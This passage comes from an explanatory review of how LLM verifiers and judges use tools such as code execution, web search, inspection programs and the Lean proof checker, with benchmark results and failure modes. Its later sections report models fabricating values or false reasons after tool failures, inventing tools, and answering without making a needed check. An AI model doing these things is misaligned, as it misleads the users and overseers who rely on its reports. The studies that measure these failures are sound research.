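| Verifier | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-Bench |
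|---|---|---|---|
| CoSineVerifier with tools | 96.6% | 91.9% | 89.7% |
| The model it started from | 94.7% | 84.1% | 82.4% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 96.1% | 88.7% | 87.5% |

The tools probably account for only part of the gain, because the training also gave the model thousands of difficult answers to check.

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a similar method to judges more generally. Its judge, TIR-Judge, can pause its reasoning to write and run code, then continue with the result. For example, if the instructions asked for exactly 200 words, it could count the words with a program instead of estimating.

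The judge trains on varied tasks and learns to score single answers, compare pairs and choose from longer lists. Its reinforcement learning runs in repeated rounds, each starting from the judge that the previous round produced. One version, TIR-Judge-Zero, learned to use code by reinforcement learning alone. By contrast, Feng and colleagues found that without worked examples, their model called its tools badly and got stuck in loops. A model's existing skill with tools may explain the difference.

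### Code

Running a program shows what it does on particular inputs. Suppose a function that identifies leap years only checks whether the year is divisible by 4. It passes tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024 but wrongly classifies 2100 as a leap year. Each test result is exact, but the bug goes unnoticed until someone thinks to test a year like 2100.

A verifier can also miss a fault because it sees too little of the code. For example, a programmer might change a function so that it returns nothing when it can't find a customer. The change looks harmless, but the program crashes if another file still expects a customer record. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that most earlier AI reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a few around them. This is the fastest way to review, but it often leaves out context that matters.

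GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could access the whole repository (a project's full set of files) and run code than when it saw only the code change. Further training for code review improved the results again. People rated the comments, which were about recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5 received repository access and code execution together, so it is unclear how much each helped.

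The improvement in both kinds of error is notable because longer lists of problems from CriticGPT, OpenAI's earlier code critic, included more real bugs but also more invented ones.

OpenAI's reviewer doesn't aim to report every possible fault. Trębacz and colleagues want it to make the comments with the highest value, where

value = *P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

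Here are some invented examples, with a programmer's time given in minutes. In each case, a false alarm adds 15 minutes to the time spent checking.

| Suspected problem | Chance it is real | Saved if real | Cost of checking | Value of the comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash, good evidence | 80% | 60 | 10 | 48 − 10 − 3 = 35 |
| Crash, weak evidence | 20% | 60 | 10 | 12 − 10 − 12 = −10 |
| Loss of customer data, weak evidence | 20% | 600 | 10 | 120 − 10 − 12 = 98 |
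| Spelling mistake in a private note | 99% | 1 | 2 | 0.99 − 2 − 0.15 ≈ −1.2 |

A doubtful code review comment can be worth making if the possible damage is large, and even a correct comment can waste a programmer's time. Running a test helps because it can confirm or rule out a suspected crash before a programmer spends time on it.

Trębacz and colleagues let the reviewer miss some bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. For a verifier that provides the reward in training, they recommend catching more bugs even if that means more false alarms, since no programmer has to deal with them. They therefore advise against using one verifier for both jobs.

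Inside OpenAI, authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is only a rough measure of accuracy, since an author may ignore a correct comment about a small problem or change harmless code to satisfy the reviewer. The rate was 46% for code that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote entirely by itself and 53% for code by people. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer still works on Codex's code, even though the same underlying model writes and reviews it. But the rates cover only the comments that the reviewer made, so they would not show whether the model overlooks its own kind of mistake.

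A formal tool can also check an explanation of code without running it. Sistla and colleagues had a model translate a code-reading agent's explanation into simple logical facts, then used a logic program to test whether the conclusion followed from them. In their simplest example, a program is allowed to pass only zeros to a function called `output`, but it sets `d` to 2 and then calls `output(d)`. From the facts that `d` is not zero and that `output` receives `d`, and the rule that any non-zero input is unsafe, the logic program derives that the code is unsafe.

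The logic program applies the rule reliably, but a model supplies the facts, and Sistla and colleagues did not check those facts against the source code. If the model had recorded `d` as zero, the logic program would have found nothing wrong. Even so, the method caught six of the agent's eight wrong judgments about whether two pieces of code did the same thing. It also confirmed the agent's reasoning on 13 of 20 bugs in which a program reads a variable before giving it a value.

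### Agents' actions

An agent's report that it has finished a task is weak evidence that it did. The *OpenComputer* benchmark (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checks the result directly. It has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, and an AI agent wrote an inspection program for each application. Depending on the application, the program may read a saved file, query the browser's database or request a document's contents from the office software. Each task has about seven checks, and the agent being tested succeeds only if all of them pass.

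People judged the agents' work on 120 tasks. The inspection programs reached the same verdict on 113 (94%), and an LLM judge did so on 95 (79%). The LLM judge had the same checklist, read the record of the agent's actions and could ask for more screenshots. The gap in agreement was smaller on individual checklist items, 97.3% against 92.2%, but one wrong item can reverse the verdict on a whole task. Some mistakes are almost invisible on screen, such as when an agent types two words into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. A program can detect this by reading each cell.

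The inspection programs had their own bugs. To find them, Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared the programs' verdicts with those of an LLM evaluator. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the program was at fault in 76 of them. Automatic repairs fixed 68 of these. On the 120 tasks that people had judged, the programs' agreement with the human verdicts rose from 85.2%, only about 6 points above the LLM judge's, to 94.1%. The repair method can't find a bug if the evaluator makes the same mistake as the program.

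Some results are hard to check from an application's data. A program can list the shapes and arrows in a diagram but may not be able to tell whether an arrow visibly joins two particular boxes. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks for reasons like this, so the 94% figure applies only to tasks that suit inspection by a program.

#### Letting the judge look for itself

A judge can choose what to inspect as it works, instead of running checks that someone wrote in advance. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 516 recorded attempts at 155 tasks, which involved web research, files and databases, or office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to recreate the final state and let the judge examine it. For the research tasks, the judge could search the web.

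Tools raised the F1 score from 59 to 72 out of 100 for GPT-5-mini at its low effort setting, and from 64 to 77 for DeepSeek-V3.2. These gains are large, but the starting scores were poor, since a judge that accepts everything scores 67 if half the attempts are successful. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 75 without tools, so a strong model that only reads the record can beat a weaker one that inspects the result.

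The benefit also varied by task. GPT-5-mini's score rose from 45 to 76 on PowerPoint tasks but only from 66 to 67 on database tasks. A higher effort setting did not reliably help. With tools, GPT-5-mini scored 72 at low effort, 76 at medium and 74 at high, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 77 with or without its reasoning stage. Allowing DeepSeek-V3.2 more tool calls improved its scores on the tasks where Shi and colleagues tried this, especially when the original limit was low.

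#### Working from screenshots

A verifier often can't return to the website where an agent worked and has only the log and screenshots. A screenshot is better evidence than the agent's own account, but a model still has to interpret it. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes lessons from building such a verifier for web tasks, called the Universal Verifier.

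The Universal Verifier's developers attribute about half of its improvement to better rubrics. When models wrote rubrics, they tended to add requirements the user never stated. They also wrote overlapping criteria, so the agent lost points several times for one early mistake. When a model wrote and scored the rubric in a single step, it fitted the criteria to what the agent had done. The Universal Verifier therefore writes the rubric from the task alone, before it is given the agent's work.

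The Universal Verifier then rates how relevant every screenshot is to each criterion, and examines the most relevant ones for that criterion. A long task can produce hundreds of screenshots, and the one that matters may show a brief message halfway through. A verifier given only the last few will miss it, and one given all of them at once may overlook it. The Universal Verifier also scores the rubric both with and without the screenshots, which exposes claims in the log that the images contradict.

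The verifier also gives separate verdicts on how well the agent acted and whether the user got the desired result. Suppose an agent finds the right product but can't buy it because the site requires a password the user did not supply. The agent acted correctly, but the purchase failed. A single verdict would either penalize the agent for something outside its control or count the failed purchase as a success. In a further step, the verifier checks for unwanted side effects, such as buying an unrequested warranty.

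The table compares the Universal Verifier with two earlier systems, using human verdicts on whether the task succeeded. In-house experts labelled 140 attempts, and outside annotators labelled another 106.

| Verifier (model) | Missed errors, in-house set | False alarms, in-house set | Missed errors, outside set | False alarms, outside set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (GPT-4o) | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
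| WebVoyager (GPT-5.2) | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge (GPT-5.2) | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier rarely accepts a failure, but it rejects almost a third of the successes. Rosset and colleagues credit its design rather than the stronger model. This seems only partly right on the in-house set, where moving WebVoyager from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 alone cut its missed errors from 45% to 10%. The outside set is the fairer test, because they used the in-house set while developing the verifier. There the design clearly reduced missed errors, to 8%, compared with 26% and 28% for the older systems on the same model.

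When the outside annotators saw the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether a task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues attribute the changes to failures that the verifier had found and the annotators had missed. Some annotators may also have simply trusted the verifier.

### Proofs

Mathematicians can write a proof in a form that a program can check line by line. The most popular language for this is Lean. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, chose Lean mainly for Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked and that new proofs can use.

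Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. It rejects an invented step, however persuasively a model writes around it. The result doesn't depend on sampling, so checking the same file again with the same version of Lean gives the same verdict. This is a much stronger guarantee than agreement between several LLM judges. It depends on the kernel being free of serious bugs, and Lean has had at least one, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean.

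A proof checker's guarantee covers the formal statement, which may differ from the claim in words, for example because a symbol has an unexpected meaning. In Lean's natural numbers, which have no negative values, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a formula with subtraction can be true in Lean and false in ordinary arithmetic.

A formal statement can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true because there are no even primes greater than 2. If a model translates a hard conjecture and accidentally adds conditions that nothing can meet, Lean will accept a trivial proof of the resulting statement. Lean also lets an author leave a marked gap in a proof or add a new axiom. A command that lists the axioms behind a theorem reveals such gaps, but no command can check whether the statement expresses what the author meant.

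Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement, and any new definitions it uses, with the original claim. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, which may run to thousands of lines. But a language model making the comparison can misread the statement, as it can any other text.

#### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

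Lean had not checked any of the three withdrawn manuscripts, which came without Lean code, although about 45% of all the manuscripts included it, according to Xena. If anything, the withdrawals show why machine-checked proofs are useful rather than counting against them, because a complete formal proof could not have relied on the invalid step.

However, a paper can come with Lean code that doesn't check its main result. TheHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon account, quotes a passage from the Xena post about the 290 theorems that came with code. For around 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. In one of these papers, OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem. The other theorems need checking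 too. Xena recommends a set of tests for Lean code written by AI, and as of November nobody had applied them systematically to OpenAI's release.

In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers arguing that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. The conjecture is that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that one counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture, and that Lean accepted a proof of one. The six papers also claim that infinitely many counterexamples exist. The theorem Lean accepted does not cover that claim, so mathematicians still have to check the written argument for it.

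## Do verifiers with tools judge better than verifiers without them?

Tools improve a judge when they can check something it would otherwise get wrong, such as whether a program works. They add little when a good prompt alone achieves most of the same improvement, and on easy tasks they can lower the judge's accuracy. Models from 2024 and 2025 benefited little from access to tools unless they also had training or a fixed procedure to follow.

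### The same judge with and without tools

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, added tools to existing judges and measured how often each version picked the better of two answers. Their system works as follows:

1. A model answers set questions about each answer, such as whether running code might help, and its replies determine which tools to use.
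2. The chosen tools check both answers. A fact-checker based on SAFE searches the web for each claim. A code tool runs and tests programs, and a maths tool uses the same code interpreter to check calculations.
3. A model reads the two answers and the tools' results, and picks the better answer.
4. If no tool looks useful, the system skips steps 2 and 3 and returns the ordinary judge's verdict.

The researchers built new test sets of paired answers in which one answer was known to be better. For long factual answers, they had GPT-4o mini answer 100 questions twice, then inserted one to three wrong names, dates or numbers into one version. For code, they paired working solutions to 310 competition problems with failed attempts by GPT-4. For arithmetic, they took 116 school maths problems that GPT-4o got wrong and paired its answers with the correct ones. They also used RewardMATH, an existing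 set of 483 maths problems.

The "simple" prompt in the table only asks the judge to pick the better answer. The "detailed" prompt, from Arena-Hard, tells the judge to write its own answer first.

| Task | Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Hard code | GPT-3.5 Turbo, simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
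| Hard code | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 75% | 93% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 88% | 93% |

On long factual answers, the detailed prompt alone raised GPT-4o's score from 63% to 78%, and tools then added only 2 points. This suggests improving a weak prompt before building a fact-checker. The better judges also did well compared with three non-expert annotators, who picked the correct version 77% of the time when they didn't call a tie.

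The gains on hard code are the largest, but the test set probably exaggerates them. Judges without tools picked the working program only 26% to 42% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 had written all the faulty programs and none of the working ones, and Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judges favoured text like their own. Running the code did more than cancel that bias, because judges that ran it were right 72% of the time.

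Tools helped much less with the school maths problems. Judges with tools reached only about 56%, and the detailed prompt without tools beat all of them. GPT-4o had failed all of these problems, so a GPT-4o judge had to reject an answer it might have given itself. A code interpreter can check a calculation, but not whether it was the right calculation for the problem. That may explain why tools did better on RewardMATH, which wasn't filtered for GPT-4o's mistakes.

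On easy coding tasks, GPT-4-class judges were already right more than 97% of the time, and tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the code-running step added noise. On general chat and safety questions, accuracy fell by less than 2 points, partly because the system fell back on the ordinary judge for 73.9% of those questions.

The researchers also read 30 of the chat and safety cases in which the system had used tools and chosen the wrong answer. In 18, the judge was wrong with or without tools. In nine, the system had picked an unsuitable tool, and six of the 18 had this problem too. For example, the right response to a dangerous request is a refusal, but the fact-checker led the judge to prefer the factually correct answer. None of the 30 cases came from the tasks that the tools were built for, so the 18 in 30 figure is weak evidence of how often tools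 fail to correct a wrong verdict on code or facts.

In a further test, GPT-4o had web search and a code interpreter, but no procedure for when to use each tool and what to do with the result. Its accuracy did not improve notably on any of four test sets, so much of the benefit came from that procedure. With the detailed prompt, GPT-4o also often ignored the required output format, so the software could not read a verdict.

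### Judges from 2025

All the judges in that study date from 2024 or earlier. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced TIR-Judge, includes a similar comparison for models from 2025. The table shows how accurately the models chose between two answers, with and without a code interpreter. The version of TIR-Judge in the table was trained from Qwen3 8B by reinforcement learning alone.

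| Test | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini with code | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 with code | TIR-Judge 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 74.8 | 78.0 | 65.5 | 65.7 | 75.7 |
| IFBench | 69.3 | 68.5 | 61.3 | 52.5 | 68.9 |
| CodeJudgeBench | 66.5 | 66.3 | 60.8 | 54.9 | 69.3 |
| RewardBench | 93.4 | 90.1 | 87.0 | 86.2 | 89.1 |
| RM-Bench | 81.9 | 80.9 | 77.9 | 77.3 | 83.7 |
| JudgeBench | 75.4 | 74.6 | 67.5 | 65.9 | 72.0 |

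Gemini gained on only one of the six tests, PPE Correctness. More than half of that gain came from a part that checks instructions such as word limits, where its accuracy rose from 75% to 84%. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* attributes some of Gemini's losses to excessive tool calls, which sometimes hit a limit before Gemini reached a verdict. Qwen3 8B lost almost 9 points on IFBench, a test of following instructions.

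The same small model scored higher on every test after training than before. The training also gave it about 26,000 examples of judging, so the improvement can't all be attributed to tools. To isolate the effect of tools, the researchers trained another version on the same data with the code interpreter switched off. The version with code was more accurate on reasoning and instruction-following, and the version without it was slightly better on chat and safety. This comparison is cleaner evidence for tools than the table, because both versions had the same training data.

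The judge also learned from the reward when not to use tools. A correct verdict earned full credit only if any code ran without errors and the judge made no more than three tool calls. On safety and general chat questions, it earned full credit only if the judge used no tools. Any other correct verdict earned a tenth as much.

One case shows how code can prevent verifier hallucinations. A user asked for a letter written entirely in capitals, with at least 40 Os. A few lines of Python can check both requirements. TIR-Judge, which used code, counted 58 Os in answer A and 60 in answer B, found lower-case letters in B, and correctly chose A. Qwen3 8B, which had no tools, counted 23 and 20 and wrongly reported that both answers were entirely in capitals. It then chose B for having more Os, although it had counted fewer in B.

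### Three benchmarks, two readings

You et al. compared several kinds of judges on RewardBench, JudgeBench and RM-Bench, whose answer pairs differ in subtle points of correctness and in style. The table shows results for four judges that use tools and three trained to reason in text alone.

| Judge | Uses tools | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Yes | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
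| Agentic Reward Model | Yes | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| VerifiAgent | Yes | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | Yes | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Think-RM | No | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |
| RM-R1 | No | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |
| RRM | No | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |

TIR-Judge leads clearly on RM-Bench, but text-only judges match it on JudgeBench, and the other tool-using judges mostly do worse. This could mean that tools add little, or that these benchmarks seldom require outside evidence. Each item is a fixed pair of answers, and a capable model can often find the mistake by reading. You et al. lean toward the second explanation, writing that such comparisons only partly capture a judge's ability to seek evidence.

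The numbers are weaker evidence for either reading than they look. The TIR-Judge paper reports 72.0 on JudgeBench, not 66.7, which would put the judge about 4 points ahead of the best text-only judge here. The 66.7 matches the paper's result for a smaller version that scored answers one at a time, so it may come from the wrong row of the paper's table.

TIR-Judge's 10-point lead on RM-Bench, by contrast, overstates the benefit of tools. Qwen3 8B already scored 77.9 there without tools or extra training, so training with tools added only about 6 points. A 32-billion-parameter version of RRM, also without tools, scored 85.4. The judges in the survey's table are also built on different models, some of them old. Findeis and colleagues couldn't get Themis to score above chance either, though they say their set-up may have been at fault.

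The second reading still seems better, because the gap is much larger where the deciding fact lies outside the text. In OpenComputer, for example, programs that inspected an agent's files matched human verdicts on 94% of tasks, compared with 79% for an LLM judge. The tool also has to suit the question, since a code interpreter can count and calculate but can't look up a date. On RewardBench 2, where a judge picks the best of several answers, TIR-Judge, which uses a code interpreter, outscored Claude Opus 4 on maths by 84.1 to 74.9 but trailed it on factual questions by 64.8 to 82.7.

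### What access to the correct answer changes

The most useful thing a lookup can return is the correct answer, so giving a judge that answer shows roughly how much a perfect lookup could help. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) did this with judges of plans written by AI agents. To renew a supplier's contract, for example, an agent might plan to call one function to find the contract, another to check its end date and a third to extend it. The benchmark has 3,808 such tasks, each with a correct sequence of calls.

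Five models wrote plans, and six judges scored them with and without the correct sequence. Each judge gave 0, 0.5 or 1 for the choice of functions, their inputs, their order and how much of the request the plan covered. A program scored the same four things by comparing the plan with the correct sequence. The judge's alignment is

alignment = average of (1 − |program's score − judge's score|)

The researchers also rewrote each request to make it more ambiguous. These results are for the most ambiguous versions:

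| Judge | SmolLM3 3B's plans, no answer given | SmolLM3 3B's plans, answer given | Llama 3.3 70B's plans, no answer given | Llama 3.3 70B's plans, answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 69.7% | 77.2% | 84.4% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 76.9% | 84.6% | 83.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.8% | 73.4% | 84.6% | 82.2% |

The correct sequence helped all three judges evaluate the weaker model's plans. With the stronger model's plans, it helped QwQ-32B but lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Across all tests, it lowered alignment by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini.

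Verma and colleagues trace the losses mainly to the scores for order. The two judges penalised workable plans that made the calls in a different order from the reference. Under the scoring rule, such strictness can produce a large error. If four of five calls are in the right place, the program gives 0.8, so a judge that gives 0 is off by 0.8, while one that gives 1 is off by 0.2.

In a control test, the researchers gave Gemini a reference sequence from a different task. On medium and hard requests, its alignment was exactly the same as with the correct sequence, and about 6 points lower than with none. This fits better with Gemini becoming stricter whenever it sees a reference, whatever the reference contains, than with the researchers' conclusion that it anchors on the reference. If Gemini had followed the reference closely, it should have done far worse with the wrong sequence than with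 the correct one. QwQ-32B did about as well with the wrong sequence as with none, so it seems to have ignored the sequence.

When they weren't given the correct sequence, six judges of very different sizes did about equally well on hard requests. For any one model's plans, the best and worst judges differed by 0.6 to 4.3 points. A larger judge gains little if its input lacks the information it needs.

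The prompt matters too. When judges had no reference, the standard prompt told them to start from a score of 1, which favours bad plans. Changing this default to 0.5 raised average alignment on the weakest model's hard plans from 70.6% to 76.2%, the same average as when judges had the correct sequence. The two averages are within about 0.1 points of each other for all five models that wrote plans. If that holds up, a one-line change to the prompt raises average alignment as much as giving judges the correct answer. But such a close match is suspicious, and someone should check it against the published data before relying on it.

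The program is also an imperfect standard. One person reviewed 120 records and agreed with the program on 92.7% of scores overall, but on only 82.5% of scores for the functions' inputs, because the program lowers scores for harmless extras.

### Do tools make scores steadier?

Tools can affect steadiness and accuracy in opposite directions. The verifier in the earlier example invents a missing minus sign on 30% of runs, so two runs disagree 42% of the time. If it checks the line with a program on 80% of runs, and the check always prevents this mistake, it invents the error on only 6% of runs (0.2 × 0.3), and two runs disagree 11% of the time.

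A verifier that relies on memory might accept a plausible but false claim on every run. If it gains a search engine and finds the contradicting source on 60% of runs, its accuracy on that claim rises from 0% to 60%, but two runs now disagree 48% of the time instead of never. A team that tracked only this flip rate would think the search engine had made the verifier worse.

The comparisons above measure accuracy, so they can't show which of these cases is more common. Findeis and colleagues ran most of their tests with five random seeds, but they report how much the average accuracy varied, not how often a verdict changed. Verma and colleagues found that changing the temperature moved one judge's average alignment by at most 0.6 points, but that average is weak evidence about single verdicts.

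Some features of tool-using judges clearly add variation. In the system that Findeis and colleagues built, if a tool looks useful for only one of the two answers, a coin toss decides between the tool-based verdict and the ordinary one, so the same pair can be judged by a different method on each run. A verdict can also go missing on one run and not the next because GPT-4o gives an unreadable reply or Gemini doesn't finish its checks.

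A small experiment could test directly whether tools make a judge's scores more stable. A team could run the same judge ten times on the same items, with and without tools, and count how often two runs disagree. It could then repeat the tool runs with saved search results. This would rule out changes in what the search engine returned, so any remaining disagreement would come from how the model chose its queries and read the evidence.

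### Questions that no lookup can settle

Some verdicts depend on a prediction or a preference rather than a recorded fact. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least 2 points apart on a 5-point scale, with strong confidence.

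Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the weakest about 41%. Guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on Fable 5's result is about 10 points either way.

The reasons the researchers disagreed with each other suggest that search could fix little. Baig and colleagues analysed transcripts of the discussions and attributed 23% of the disagreements to different expectations, for example about how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% to weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Only 9% arose because one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work, which is the kind of gap a search engine fills best.

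Some of the models' errors also didn't come from missing facts. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. Hiding that question raised accuracy by 17 points, but this was measured on only 18 pairs.

Baig and colleagues did not compare judges with and without search, so the benchmark can't rule out that search would help. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* asked whether the models had web access, and argued that the models and the researchers had too few resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer.

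*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), a much larger study, included a model that retrieves literature. It compared automatic judges with 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas, and none reproduced the experts' judgments well. The LLM judges often gave nearly identical, middling scores. They also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own, which the expert ratings did not support.

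Newer models may do better. *InsightPro* (2026) had three experts score 72 research ideas from six AI systems. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, and the experts' scores correlated with each other's at 0.57. Matching the experts as well as they match each other is a modest standard and leaves much uncertain about an idea's quality, because the experts often disagreed, most of all about whether an idea was sound. The ideas also came from competing systems, so some may have been easy to tell apart.

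### Cost and delay

Checking facts takes far more work than reading an answer once. The tool steps used most of the computing power in the tests by Findeis and colleagues, who therefore reused the same tool runs for every judge they compared. Most of the long factual answers had about five sentences. Min and colleagues found 4.4 claims per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies, and at that rate a pair of five-sentence answers contains about 44 claims. The fact-checker can run up to three searches per claim, or 132 in all, and it also needs model calls to split the text and read the results, while an ordinary judge needs one call in total.

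Searches are cheap. At HalluHard's cost of roughly a tenth of a cent per claim, searches for a pair with 44 claims would cost about 4 cents, or $400 for 10,000 such pairs, excluding the model's fees. That is affordable for a monthly benchmark, but training can require many more verdicts.

Delay depends on how many steps must run one after another. A verifier can check 44 claims at the same time, but it can't refine a search until it has read the previous results. Five rounds of searching at 4 seconds each take 20 seconds, however many computers are available. You et al. warn that such delays limit the use of these judges in live moderation and in training, where the reward isn't available until the judge finishes.

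Tools don't always slow a judge down. The TIR-Judge paper reports no added delay compared with text-only judges, because training favoured short analyses with few tool calls. Tools can also save time, as when one line of code counts letters that the judge would otherwise count at length and unreliably in text. Web search is less likely to save time, because each result gives the model more text to read.

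## What happens when the tool is wrong, finds nothing or is misread?

A grounded verifier can fail at every step of a check, and the worst failures give no sign of an error. Models usually report a clear error message honestly, but they do worse with an empty result or a plausible but false document. They also check a tool's output more often when it reports a problem than when it reports none. Deference is a verifier's tendency to accept what a tool reports without checking it.

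In the notation of You and colleagues, a judge that gathers evidence works in a loop. At step *t* it takes an action *a*ₜ, such as a search, receives a result *o*ₜ, and updates its record *s*ₜ of what it has found so far:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = u(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

The judge can choose the wrong action, receive a bad result, or misread a good one. It can also record a result for an action it never took.

### Choosing the wrong check

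A tool can give a correct answer to the wrong question. A proof checker may accept a formal statement that differs in meaning from the original natural-language claim, and Findeis and colleagues' system sometimes sent a question to an unsuitable tool.

Models also use tools that cannot help. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 296 requests that each needed a particular tool, but supplied only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response was to say that no suitable tool was available. Qwen3-32B used the irrelevant tool or made up a more suitable one in 46.6% of cases with reasoning off and 50.7% with reasoning on. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, reasoning raised the rate from 36.2% to 56.8%.

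The opposite mistake is to skip a check that would settle the matter. In one example from *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a field in a small table contained "NOT_SUPPLIED". A Qwen model had instructions to treat missing values as unknown, not false, and could make one call to fill in the field. It wrote that the missing value could change the result, then gave a firm answer without making the call. The task was artificial, and one example can't show how common the mistake is.

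### Why "not found" is not "false"

A search can come back empty because the record does not exist, because the database does not hold it, or because the query missed it. Suppose a verifier looks up 100 real citations and 10 invented ones in a database that holds 90% of real papers. It finds 90 of the real ones. The other 10 real citations and all 10 invented ones come back as "not found", so half of the "not found" citations are real.

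More generally, with *R* real citations, *F* invented ones and a database that covers a share *c* of real papers,

share of "not found" that is invented = *F* / (*F* + *R*(1 − *c*))

| Coverage | Share invented, 10 invented per 100 real | Share invented, 1 invented per 100 real |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 2% |
| 90% | 50% | 9% |
| 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A "not found" result multiplies the odds that a citation is invented by 1/(1 − *c*), where *c* is the share of real citations the database covers. That factor is 10 at 90% coverage and 100 at 99%. Even a factor of 100 leaves plenty of doubt if very few citations are invented.

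Searches that miss papers in the database have the same effect as lower coverage. If the search finds only 95% of the real papers in the database, it finds 85.5 of the 100 real papers on average. About 24.5 citations then come back as "not found", and only 41% of them are invented. Another query may recover some of the missed papers, but not those the database lacks. Coverage may also differ by type of source. A database could hold nearly every recent physics paper but few old book chapters, so failing to find a book chapter would be much weaker evidence that it was invented than the database's overall coverage suggests.

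A technical fault can look like an empty result too. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values such as an account balance, made it call the right tool, and always returned something unusable. Under an ordinary prompt, 14.1% of its responses were dishonest by their definition: the model stated a value that the result could not support, or gave a false reason for refusing. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool admitted that it had failed:

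| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| A server error or a timeout | 0% |
| "Success" with no data | 8.1% |
| "Success" with outdated data | 18.6% |
| "Success" with a corrupted value | 23.3% |
| "Success" with the value redacted | 45.3% |

The last figure probably overstates the harm, because it counts responses that only repeat the placeholder, which few readers would mistake for a balance. Reading missing data as zero or "none" is more dangerous. A verifier that does this after a broken lookup will report that a real record does not exist.

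### When the source is outdated or false

Once a search returns a document, the model has to decide how far to trust it. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six then-current models on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses and sports records. It altered the answer in a relevant document, then compared each model's response with the answer the model gave without the document. When the model had been right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o switched to the document's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3% of the time. The abstract's figure of "over 60%" fits only GPT-4o and GPT-3.5.

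Claude Opus resisted false documents much better than GPT-4o and used correct ones about as often. When the document was right and the model had been wrong, both models adopted the document's answer about 90% of the time. This matters because a model that ignored every document would never be misled but would gain nothing from searching.

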